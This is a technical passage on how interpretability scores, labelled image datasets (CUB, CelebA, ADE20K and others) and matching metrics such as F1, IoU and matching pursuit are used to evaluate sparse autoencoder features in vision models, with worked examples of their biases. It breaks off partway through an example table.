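The overall percentage comes from pairs that the researchers chose so that small and large gaps would be roughly equally common. In an actual SAE, most gaps are small. The standard deviation of MS is 0.17 or 0.19 in the study's last-layer CLIP SAEs, so two features drawn at random differ by at most about 0.27 on average. For gaps between 0.2 and 0.3, people agreed with the score 71% of the time. MS is therefore fairly good at separating the clearest features from the most muddled, but much weaker at ranking two ordinary ones.

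The participants also saw only top-activating images, so their answers are evidence that MS measures how similar those images look, but not that it measures how accurately a feature fires.

### Alike for the wrong reason

MS depends on which images activate a feature, not on what in those images activates it. Suppose a feature fires on photographs of one species of wading bird, nearly all taken at the water's edge. The photographs share a species, pose, background and kind of light. If the collection has few pictures of similar water without the bird, MS is high whether the feature responds to the bird or to the ripples around its legs, so a researcher who wrongly names the feature after the bird can't detect the mistake from the score. Like a row of top images, MS also doesn't measure recall. A feature that fires on three nearly identical striped bellies and misses a thousand others can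 score close to 1.

The opposite error, a score that is too low, affects features for properties that very different things share. A "yellow" feature that fires on goldfinches, taxis and lemons responds to a single property, but DINOv2's embeddings of those pictures may not be similar. The "crash" feature that Stevens and colleagues found, which covers cars, planes and cartoons, could score too low for the same reason.

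In an experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs sorted by taxonomy, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with five nested groups of features. Average MS rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, where the top images for each feature also showed somewhat more closely related organisms. They reasonably conclude that the later groups contain the most specialised features, but this also means that the score favours narrow features over broad ones, even when the broad ones are just as consistent.

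A high score does not guarantee a specific effect on the model either. Pach and colleagues inserted SAE features into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and reported that a feature for golden retrievers could trigger any dog-related output.

### Predicting activations from a description

The automated interpretability score (AIS) tests a description by using it to make predictions. OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023 for neurons in language models, where a language model can read the text that activates a neuron. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images by turning the images into text:

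1. They train an SAE on patch vectors.
2. They divide each image into a grid of four by four cells, and LLaVA writes a short caption for each cell, covering its texture, shapes and colours.
3. For each feature, they take the ten images with the highest average activation. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads the captions and activations for five of them, with activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence about what the feature responds to.
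4. The same language model receives that sentence and the captions for ten other images, namely the remaining five top images and five random ones. It predicts the feature's activation in all 160 cells.
5. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and around 0 for unrelated numbers. Averaging over features gives a mean AIS for the SAE.

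Their published example shows that a feature's explanation can score well despite clear problems. Gemma's explanation was that the feature responds to green vegetation, especially the textures of leaves and grass, and the predictions reached a correlation of 0.76. But one of the strongest activations in the examples given to Gemma, a 6, came from a cell whose caption describes blue sky and white clouds. Either the feature responds to more than vegetation or the caption was wrong, and the score doesn't show which. Several predictions were also far too high, such as 9 where the actual value was 5. Correlation doesn't penalize such overestimates as long as high predictions go with high values.

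AIS has an advantage over MS. It predicts activations cell by cell, so a description of the bird should score poorly if the feature actually fires on the water. The description is also tested on images that were not used to generate it, although half of these are still top-activating images.

### How far the controls go

As a check, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the cells. Mean AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the information the captions contain about each cell. But shuffling destroys all of this information at once, so it cannot show how much the description itself contributes. Swapping descriptions between features would test that more directly.

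The score also varies with the language model. On the same SAE and dataset, mean AIS ranged from 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter model. It was 0.33 with the largest model, which has 26 billion parameters. A low AIS can therefore come from an obscure feature, a poor caption or a weak language model, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge.

Their user survey had 21 participants, but they excluded five for vague or missing descriptions, leaving 16. Participants studied example images with the activations marked for two features, one for branches and one for water. They described each feature, then predicted its activations on a simpler scale of 0 to 2. Six of the twenty test images had no variation to predict because the feature was at zero in every cell. On the other fourteen, Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as people did, with a correlation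 of 0.62 and a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

That interval is compatible with anything from a weak to a very strong relationship. More importantly, the correlation is across images, while researchers use AIS to compare features. Results for two features, both easy to name, cannot show that people would rank hundreds of features in the same order as the score. Gemma did score higher than the average participant on both features (0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), so using captions as an intermediate step did not prevent good predictions in these cases.

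Captions may be a bigger problem for finer attributes. Many captions in the published examples mention intricate patterns or a mix of brown, black and white, which could describe a striped belly, a spotted breast or a barred wing. If the captions don't distinguish these, a feature that detects exactly one of them will get a mediocre score. Gemma's descriptions across all the experiments use mostly similar, general terms.

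### Twenty-seven configurations

Chiaburu and colleagues applied AIS, MS and several other measures to every combination of three image datasets, three vision models and three SAE types (ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit). Matching pursuit selects features one at a time, each time choosing the best match for what remains unexplained. All the dictionaries had 12,288 features, and AIS covered the 200 with the highest average activation among those that fired often enough.

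The other measures include coherence, which is the largest cosine similarity between the directions of any two features, and an "OOD score", which is high when the features' directions lie far from any real patch vector. Connectivity is the share of feature pairs that fire together on at least one image. This table shows some of the results, with MS and AIS averaged over the nine configurations of each SAE type.

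| SAE type | Features firing per patch | $R^2$ | Coherence | MS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Chiaburu and colleagues counted a correlation as high if it reached 0.6 in either direction. Only three pairs of measures met this threshold, all among sparsity, coherence and the OOD score, and only one of the three correlations had the expected sign. The sparser SAEs had directions that overlapped more, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis they should overlap less. MS and AIS did not correlate strongly with each other (about −0.33, calculated from the published averages) or with any other measure. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to establish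 that vision SAEs are interpretable.

Every configuration had an $R^2$ of at least 0.89, but mean AIS ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction did not ensure that Gemma could describe the features.

The lack of correlations is weaker evidence. The 27 configurations are not independent, because much of the variation is between the three SAE types. For instance, the unexpected link between sparsity and coherence mostly reflects the gap between the ReLU SAEs and the other two types. Connectivity equals 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 configurations, so it has almost no variation that could correlate with other scores.

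Most of these SAEs are also far from sparse. The ReLU and TopK SAEs use several times more active features than there are numbers in the patch vectors they reconstruct (384 or 768, depending on the vision model), which makes a high $R^2$ easy to reach. For each vision model, the coherence of the ReLU dictionaries is identical to four decimal places across all three datasets, which suggests that training barely moved their directions from their random starting point. Only the matching pursuit SAEs are close to the sparsity that other researchers use, and they have the highest AIS in six of the nine combinations of dataset and vision model.

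The formula used for MS is also a problem, because dividing by the number of pairs rewards features that are active on many images. For every dataset and vision model, MS ranks the SAEs in the same order as their number of active features, with the ReLU SAE highest and matching pursuit lowest. MS is also always highest on the dataset that contains only birds, where any two pictures are fairly similar. Chiaburu and colleagues used a different model to judge similarity for each vision model they studied, which also shifts the scale. They report that DINOv2's raw activations score higher on MS than SAE features but lower on AIS, and they treat this as another sign that the two scores disagree. Raw activations are dense, so the formula alone could explain their higher MS. Recalculating MS with the formula from the proceedings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of formula.

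Some disagreement should remain even then, because the scores measure different things. A feature for "yellow" could have a low MS and a high AIS, since its images vary but its activations are easy to predict from a description of colours. The reverse could be true of a feature for a subtle feather pattern in one species.

### Testing a description on whole images

Multimodal models can now read images directly, so captions are no longer needed. Meissen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label a feature from example images and then classify up to 200 new images by whether the label applied. They compared these classifications with whether the feature fired. Half of the new images activated the feature and half did not, so guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5.

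One test of the method used synthetic faces and linear classifiers trained to detect known attributes. The attributes' true names scored 0.88 and the generated labels scored 0.85, so the score was high when the right answer was available. For SAE features on faces, tissue slides and satellite images, the best settings gave an F1 between 0.67 and 0.71.

Using only the most strongly activating images as examples lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.64 on tissue slides and from 0.71 to 0.65 on satellite images, compared with sampling more widely from the images on which a feature fires. One feature for pale staining may have responded most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but do not represent pale staining.

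The balanced test set makes a label look more precise than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a label applies to 70% of the images on which a feature fires and to 5% of the others. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the feature fires on 93% of the images that fit the label. But many SAE features fire on 1% of images or fewer. At 1%, that share falls to 12%.

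## Image datasets with attribute labels: what they record and where they err

Precision, recall and F1 require labels that record which images show an attribute, made by someone who has not looked at the SAE. Few datasets label details as fine as a striped belly, but CUB-200-2011, the set of bird photographs on which Stevens and colleagues trained their species classifier, does. Its labels contain errors, so a feature's score also depends on the annotators' accuracy.

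### How people labelled CUB

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the images from Flickr, and several Mechanical Turk workers checked each one. The 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. For each photograph, workers answered one question per group. Five workers also clicked on each of 15 body parts, and the dataset stores the median position.

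The README in GitHub's copy of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* specifies the format of the attribute file. Each line holds five numbers, shown here with invented values:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 4512 | One photograph |
| Attribute | 240 | "Belly pattern: striped" |
| Present | 1 | 1 for yes, 0 for no |
| Certainty | 3 | From 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely) |
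| Time | 6.4 | Seconds the worker spent |

The file has 312 attribute records for each of 11,788 images, or about 3.7 million in total. An average image has 32 of the 312 attributes, about one in ten, by the count Klotz and colleagues use.

The certainty field matters because the belly may be hidden in an image. The record may then have 0 for presence and 1 for certainty, and a test that ignores certainty will count the hidden belly as one without stripes. Dropping these records avoids the problem but leaves fewer images.

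Each photograph's attribute labels came from a single worker. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that these workers were not bird experts and that some options are hard to tell apart, so one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. Wah and colleagues themselves warn that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjective judgement than species labels.

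### Labels for a photograph and labels for a species

Many researchers use a simplified version of CUB from *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts attributes and then uses them to predict the class. To reduce noise in the training labels, *Concept Bottleneck Models* takes a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. The paper then keeps only the attributes present in at least ten species, which reduces the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

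The vote removes careless mistakes but also real differences between photographs. A female may lack the male's red breast, and a bird facing away shows no breast, yet both get their species' breast-color label.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers gave with full certainty discards almost half the pairs and raises agreement to just 84%, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement. In roughly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw the attribute in the photograph but the species label marks it as absent.

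The remaining 18% is not an error rate, because the two labels disagree even when a worker correctly records a plain breast on a female of a red-breasted species.

### What other datasets record

Other datasets differ in what they label, whether they give locations, and what a missing label means.

| Dataset | Contents | Labels apply to | Location | If something is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 312 bird attributes, 11,788 images | Each image, or each species after voting | 15 body-part points | Recorded, with certainty |
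| CelebA | 40 face attributes, 202,599 images | Each image | Five facial points | Recorded |
| COCO | Everyday objects, no attributes | Each object | Outlines | Implied if no worker marks the category |
| ADE20K | Almost 2,700 classes of objects and parts, about 25,000 images | Each object or part | Outlines | Unlabelled |
| Fish-Vista | 10 fish body parts, about 4,600 outlined images | Each part | Outlines | Implied by a missing outline |
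| Broden | Objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, pooled from older datasets | Regions or whole images | Outlines for most | Mostly unlabelled |
| Visual Attributes in the Wild | Attributes of objects in everyday photographs | Each object | Outlines or boxes | Recorded for some attributes |
| PACO | Objects, their parts and the attributes of both | Each object or part | Outlines | Recorded for fully labelled objects |

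The last column determines whether precision is meaningful. If a feature for "cushion" fires on an image without a cushion label, the feature may be wrong, or the annotator may have missed the cushion. To prevent such gaps, COCO had eight workers check each image for every group of categories and counted a category as present if any of them marked it, according to *Microsoft COCO* (2014). Later stages dealt with false positives. A missing COCO label is therefore fairly good evidence that the object is absent. However, the labels name only objects, so they can test a feature for zebras but not one for stripes.

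ADE20K has a much larger vocabulary. *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Image Segmentation in Real-Time* (2020) gives an average of 19.5 labelled objects per image, all outlined by one expert. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) compares this expert with two experienced outside annotators on 20 images. Even the closer of the two disagreed with the expert on 58.5% of pixels: 7.9% because of different outlines, 14.9% because of different names, and 35.8% because the outside annotator had not labelled the object. Competent annotators can therefore label quite different sets of objects in the same image, so a test that treats every unlabelled object as absent will count some correct feature activations as errors.

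Location labels allow a stricter test of patch-level features. With outlines of parts, a researcher can check whether a "dorsal fin" feature fires on the fin or on the water above it. CUB marks body parts with points, which allow a rougher check that the strongest patch for "striped belly" lies near the belly point, as it should. CelebA's five points are all on the face, so they are little help in testing a "necklace" feature.

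Test images should also be absent from the SAE's training data. Caltech warns on the official CUB page that some of the dataset's photographs also appear in ImageNet, a common source of training images for vision SAEs.

### A perfect feature with an F1 of 0.80

Labelling errors lower the score of even a perfect feature. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped belly. Annotators mark 80 of these and mistakenly mark 20 others. A perfect feature fires on exactly the 100 striped birds. Measured against the labels, it has 80 true positives, 20 false positives (striped birds that the annotators missed) and 20 false negatives (plain birds that they marked). Its precision and recall are both 80/100, so its F1 is 0.80.

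The annotators labeled 960 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, an error rate of only 4%. These errors lower F1 by a fifth because F1 is calculated without the 880 plain birds that everyone got right.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of images that truly show the attribute, $s$ the share of those that annotators mark, and $f$ the share of the other images that they mark by mistake. A perfect feature then scores

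$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi s}{\pi + \pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.10, $s$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 20/900, or about 0.022. If $s$ and $f$ stay the same but only 20 of the 1,000 birds have the attribute, $\pi$ falls to 0.02 and the perfect feature's F1 falls to 0.55. A low score for a rare attribute may therefore reflect label errors more than the quality of the SAE, and averaging F1 over common and rare attributes mixes the two.

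A feature that shares the annotators' mistakes can also score higher than one that detects stripes perfectly. If annotators tend to mistake the shadows of reeds for stripes and to overlook stripes on distant birds, a feature that makes the same errors could fire on exactly the 100 photographs they marked as striped. Its F1 would be 1.00 when measured against their labels, but 0.80 against correct ones. This is a particular concern with linear probes, because they learn from the labels and can pick up the annotators' consistent mistakes.

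When label errors are random, comparisons between SAEs are more reliable than absolute scores. If two SAEs are tested on the same attribute with the same labels, the same errors affect both scores, so the better SAE will usually still score higher.

### Error rates that people have measured

*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of classifiers for closely related categories, reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. Its corrected version of the dataset, CUB++, omits photographs of birds outside the 200 species, which leaves 11,536 images.

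No comparable check of the attribute labels against bird experts seems to exist. Indirect evidence suggests the labels are noisy or incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the 112 attributes that workers recorded for each photograph, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. The linear classifier that Stevens and colleagues trained on CLIP's activations reached 79.9%. Part of this gap must come from visual details that the attributes don't cover, so the gap can't be converted into an error rate for the labels.

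In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 CelebA face images for 40 attributes. They disagreed on only 3 images for "eyeglasses" but on 512 for "high cheekbones", about as many as coin tosses would produce. No feature can score well on an attribute that two careful people cannot label consistently. The two labellers agreed on at least 95% of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes.

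For those 12 attributes, Wu and colleagues then compared the labels supplied with CelebA with a consensus of two annotators. The final column below shows the result of the previous section's calculation, using their error rates and each attribute's frequency in the roughly 10,000 images from their study of duplicate faces.

| Attribute | Wrong among images marked "yes" | Wrong among images marked "no" | F1 of a perfect feature |
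|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.43% | 0.94 |
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.78% | 0.66 |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.41% | 0.67 |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 0.96% | 0.54 |

"Gray hair" and "bald" have almost the same limit for different reasons. Many people marked bald are not bald. For gray hair, the larger problem is that a small share of the very many images marked "no" are mislabeled. An audit that checked only positive labels would miss those errors.

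Some of these errors come from unclear definitions. Wu and colleagues mention short facial hair as a source of ambiguity, and a feature whose cutoff differs from the labellers' will score lower even if it is consistent. These limits for CelebA can't be applied to CUB, but they show that errors in a professionally labelled dataset can limit a perfect feature to an F1 near 0.6.

### When a species feature passes for an attribute feature

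Birds of one species in CUB also share most of their attributes, a problem that more accurate labels would not solve. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 photographs show birds with visibly striped bellies, and that 54 of these are among the 60 photographs of species A. A feature that responds to the head of species A fires on all 60 of those photographs and no others. For "striped belly", its precision is 54/60, its recall is 54/100 and its F1 is 0.68, even though it does not respond to stripes.

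Researchers sometimes match several features to one attribute, which can make the error larger. If a second feature recognises species B, the two together fire on 100 photographs, 90 of them striped, for an F1 of 0.90. Species-level labels can raise the score further. After a majority vote, all photographs of A and B count as striped and, if no other species passes the vote, no other photographs do. The pair then scores 1.00, even though its features recognise species rather than stripes.

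Saralajew and colleagues found this shortcut in supervised models. If a model's predictions matched exactly what workers saw in each photograph, they would agree with the species-level labels only 82% of the time. One of their models reached 95.8%, so it must predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

They also checked which part of the image each attribute score came from, using a network that computes the score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. They counted how often the strongest patch was within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird from the correct body part. When they trained the network on species-level labels, the strongest patch was that close for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the network often scored body attributes from patches on the head. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were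 59% and 46%.

An SAE trains without labels, so it doesn't learn this shortcut from them. The shortcut becomes a risk when a researcher later searches thousands of features for the one that best fits a set of labels. If those labels correlate with species, the search will favour species features.

One check is to compare photographs within a species. A true stripe feature should fire on the 54 visibly striped birds of species A and not on the other 6, while a species feature should fire on all 60. With only 6 birds in the comparison group, a few labelling errors could change the result. Another check is to count how many species a feature responds to, since a stripe feature should also fire on striped birds from unrelated species. Neither check can separate stripes from another trait that always accompanies them, which requires images in which only the stripes change.

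### Features without a matching label

Most features in a large SAE cannot match any label. Even if three different features matched each of CUB's 312 attributes, they would make up only 936 of the 24,576 features in an SAE like the one Stevens and colleagues trained, or just under 4%. A score averaged over attributes measures how well the SAE covers the labeled attributes and gives almost no information about the other 96% of its features.

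An unmatched feature may respond to unrelated things, or it may respond consistently to something nobody labelled, such as ripples on water, a photographer's flash or a feather pattern missing from the bird guide. F1 is low in both cases. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) met this limit while tracking how features develop as a model learns, in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. Linear probes could follow only attributes already annotated, so the researchers used SAE features instead. They treat these features as candidates and accept that some may be useful to the model without having a simple name.

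Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are best at finding such unlabelled concepts, though their evidence comes mainly from language models. When researchers specify a concept in advance, simpler methods often do better. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did not beat classifiers using the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since an SAE's code cannot contain more information than the activations it came from. SAEs have done better when researchers are looking for a concept that answers a question, such as what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be an everyday idea such as surprise, which is "unknown" only in the sense that nobody knew beforehand that it was the relevant one.

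If they are right, a test with fixed labels evaluates SAEs on the task where SAEs are least needed and does not measure their main advantage. An SAE with a feature that distinguished two species in a new way would not score higher on CUB for it.

Beattie and colleagues also want to use SAEs for discovery, but they start with known concepts because unknown ones have no labels to check against. They train the SAE without labels, then check whether it has found concepts that biologists or annotators had already named. On Fish-Vista, they trained an SAE on 56,300 fish images and tested it on the separate set of images with outlined body parts. For seven of the ten parts, the best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3. On ADE20K, the same type of SAE reached this level for 58% of classes.

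This requirement is sensible because a method that can't find a fish's head without labels gives little reason to trust the stranger things it finds. But in the Fish-Vista results, body parts that covered more patches were easier to recover, and rare ones were much harder. New discoveries are likely to be rare or subtle, since people would probably have noticed large and common features already. Success with known concepts therefore supports the method in general more than it supports any particular new feature.

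Once someone has proposed a name for an unmatched feature, people can label images for that concept. For example, annotators who don't know when the feature fires could mark which images in a random sample show "ripples on water", and the researcher could then calculate precision and recall as for any other attribute. Labeling images for every feature would be far too expensive, but it is feasible for the few on which a scientific claim depends.

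### Labels made with the help of an SAE

Machine annotation could make labels cheaper, and SAEs can help produce them. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on DINOv2's patch vectors from a large collection of insect photographs. For each species, they kept features that fired strongly and made up a larger share of firings in that species than in its genus. They drew boxes around the patches where these features fired and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images and text as input, to describe the body part in each box. This produced about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images, such as "thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" for a leg.

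Three experts rated the correctness of 30 randomly chosen descriptions from each version of the method on a scale from 1 to 5. Descriptions based on three images averaged 3.91 with the SAE's boxes and 3.15 without them. The gap is large for samples of this size, but all three raters helped write the paper. The ratings also don't account for traits the method missed.

Pahuja and colleagues then used the descriptions to train BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology. Its accuracy at naming insect species in a separate set of field photographs rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on the same images with species names alone gave 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added only 0.3 points.

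These labels may be useful for studying insects, but using them to test the SAE that helped to make them would be circular. An image can receive a label for a trait only if a feature fired on it, so images that the feature missed are never labelled. The earlier feature, for example, fired on 40 bird photographs, including 30 of the 50 with striped bellies. If a language model correctly labelled those 30 as striped and wrongly labelled 2 of the other 10 the same way, the new dataset would have 32 birds labelled as striped, and the feature would have fired on all of them. Its recall would appear to be 100% instead of 60%, and its F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.89.

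This problem would be milder for a different SAE trained on the same vision model. If DINOv2 barely represents some trait, both SAEs are likely to miss it, and the labels will have the same gap.

The circularity comes from choosing images by their activations, not from using a machine to label them. Meissen and colleagues, for instance, also used machine labels for images on which the feature did not fire. Machine labels can support a fair test if the labeling model is given a random sample of images and no information about the SAE, and if its labels are checked against human labels on part of that sample.

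## Matching features to labelled attributes

A labelled dataset records which photographs show a striped belly, but a researcher still has to work out which SAE feature, if any, matches that label. Researchers usually compare every feature's firings with the labels and keep the best match. The result depends on how they pool activations across patches, decide what counts as firing and measure agreement.

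### Network Dissection

This method is older than SAEs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used it to name the units of convolutional networks, an earlier type of image model in which each unit produces a map of activations across the picture. They compared every unit with the labels in Broden:

1. They recorded the unit's activation at every location in every image and set a threshold that only 0.5% of locations exceed.
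2. They enlarged each activation map to the size of its label map and marked the area above the threshold.
3. For each label, they added up the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap, and divided it by the area that either region covers.
4. They named the unit after the label with the highest ratio, provided it was above 0.04.

The ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). With $M$ for the marked area and $L$ for the labelled area, summed over images,

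$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum \lvert M \cap L \rvert}{\sum \lvert M \cup L \rvert}$$

An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08, which is a weak match. But the threshold in step 1 limits the IoU a unit can reach on large concepts. If sky covers 10% of the image area, a unit that fires on 0.5% of the area can't have an IoU above 0.05, even if every firing falls on sky.

Bau and colleagues had human raters check the automatic names against 15 highly activating images for each unit of a network trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for simple colours and textures.

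"Network Dissection" tested whether a match depends on the particular unit or only on its layer. It applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which preserves all of the layer's information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The number of distinct labels with a matching unit fell by 80%. Matching scores therefore depend on the chosen directions, so they can be used to test whether an SAE has found better directions than the neurons.

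Bau and colleagues looked for the label that best matched each unit, which shows how many units have a matching label. Klotz and colleagues search in the other direction, for the features that best match each attribute, so their method shows how many attributes have a matching feature.

### Pooling and thresholds

CUB's attribute labels apply to whole photographs, so a patch-level feature needs a single value for each photograph. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 on the four patches that show a striped belly and 0 on the other 192, which gives an average of about 0.10. On a second photograph, without stripes, it has a value of 0.2 on every patch, so its average is 0.20. Averaging therefore ranks the photograph without stripes above the striped one, whereas taking the maximum ranks them correctly.

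If any value above zero counts as firing, taking the maximum over an image's patches gives the same result as taking the average, because the average is above zero whenever the maximum is. A single mistaken patch then makes the whole image count as firing. If a feature fires by mistake on 1% of patches, independently, an image with 196 patches has an 86% chance of at least one mistake. Real mistakes probably cluster in certain images, so the actual rate would be lower, but a feature that is right about nearly all patches can still be wrong about most images. Requiring a higher value or several active patches reduces the problem but means missing small or distant birds.

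Zero is a natural threshold for SAE features because they are exactly zero on most inputs. Bau and colleagues needed a different rule for ordinary units, so they marked the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. That rule can't be applied directly to SAE features. If a feature fires on only 0.1% of patches, the cutoff for the top 0.5% is zero, and a program that marks every value at or above the cutoff would mark every patch in the dataset.

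A researcher can also use the labels to choose the best threshold for each feature. This usually raises the scores, so the final score should come from images that were not used to choose the threshold.

### How a rare attribute changes the ranking

In this invented example, feature X fires on 90% of the images that show an attribute and on 5% of the others. Feature Y fires on 50% of the images with the attribute and on 0.1% of the others. The table compares the two features on 10,000 images in two cases, one where 3,000 images show the attribute and one where 100 do. Balanced accuracy is the average of a feature's accuracy on images with the attribute and its accuracy on images without it.

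| Measure | X, 3,000 images | Y, 3,000 images | X, 100 images | Y, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 84.9% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 75.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% |

For the common attribute, X scores higher on all four measures. For the rare one, Y scores higher on F1 and correlation because X has 495 false positives and only 90 correct firings. X still scores higher on balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on how many images lack the attribute. Y scores higher on accuracy, but a feature that never fires would score 99.0% on that measure.

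IoU and F1 always rank two features in the same order for a given attribute, because each can be computed from the other:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

Averaged over attributes, however, F1 and IoU can rank SAEs differently. Suppose one SAE has an F1 of 0.50 on each of two attributes, and another has 0.90 and 0.08. The first has the higher average F1 (0.50 against 0.49), but the second has the higher average IoU (0.43 against 0.33) because IoU gives more credit for a few excellent matches.

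Average precision doesn't require a threshold, but it still depends on how rare the attribute is. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the attribute, so a score of 0.2 is good for an attribute found in 0.1% of images but poor for one found in 15%.

### Checking the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures with two checks. If a label describes a unit well, damaging the label should lower the score. In the missing-labels test, they removed the label from each image that had it with a probability of one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other images until about twice as many had it, to imitate a label that is too broad.

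They ran both tests on neurons and linear probes from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if the score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. These are some of the results for real units:

| Measure | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
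| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on top and random images only | 87.8% | 60.3% |

The table uses "precision" and "recall" in their more common sense, in which a feature's firing predicts the label. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the firing.

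Precision fails the extra-labels test because a feature that fires only on dogs also fires only on animals, so "animal" gets the same perfect precision as "dog". Rating only the most highly activating images has the same weakness, because it measures precision among those images. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. In their simulations, every measure except precision passed the extra-labels test when units fired on more than 10% of inputs, but SAE features usually fire much less often.

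The last row of the table also matters for the automated interpretability score, which Chiaburu and colleagues computed from a similar mix of top-activating and random images. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled 25 of each, the correlation often failed to show that a label was too broad. A general description such as "green vegetation" could therefore score too high.

In a second experiment, they used units whose meaning was already known, such as the output neuron for an ImageNet class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept using several metrics, and measured how well each metric separated correct pairings from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and precision 0.67. They suggest that F1 did worse than correlation because converting activations to yes or no values discards information and no single threshold suits all neurons.

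The second problem should be smaller for SAE features, which have a natural threshold at zero, but the experiments did not include SAEs. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because they damage labels at random and so can't show whether a measure would detect a feature that responds to one striped species instead of stripes. F1 would miss such a feature, as in the earlier example where two species features had a combined F1 of 0.90.

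### Matching one feature or several

In one-to-one matching, each attribute gets the single feature with the highest F1. If $y_a$ lists the images labelled with attribute $a$, and $z_l$ lists the images on which feature $l$ fires, the match is

$$l_a^* = \arg\max_{l} F_1(y_a, z_l)$$

The same feature can match several attributes. A "yellow" feature, for example, might be the best match for yellow heads, yellow crowns and yellow throats.

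If an SAE has split an attribute among several features, each may have a low F1 even though together they cover it well. Klotz and colleagues therefore developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds a matched set one feature at a time. It chooses features by $F_\beta$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision when $\beta$ is below 1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

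They recommend a $\beta$ of 0.5. Precision matters more at this stage because later features can add missing images but can't remove false positives. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty matched set. The residual, which lists the labelled images not yet covered, starts as all images with the attribute.
2. Compute $F_{0.5}$ between each feature's firings and the residual, and pick the feature with the highest value.
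3. Remove from the residual every image on which that feature fires.
4. Combine its firings with those of the features already in the set, so that an image counts if at least one of them fires.
5. Compute F1 between the combined firings and the original labels. If it has not risen, discard the new feature and stop. Otherwise, keep the feature and return to step 2, until the set has $k$ features.

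For example, suppose an attribute appears on images 1 to 4, and the SAE has three features.

| Feature | Fires on images | F1 alone | $F_{0.5}$, first round | $F_{0.5}$, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
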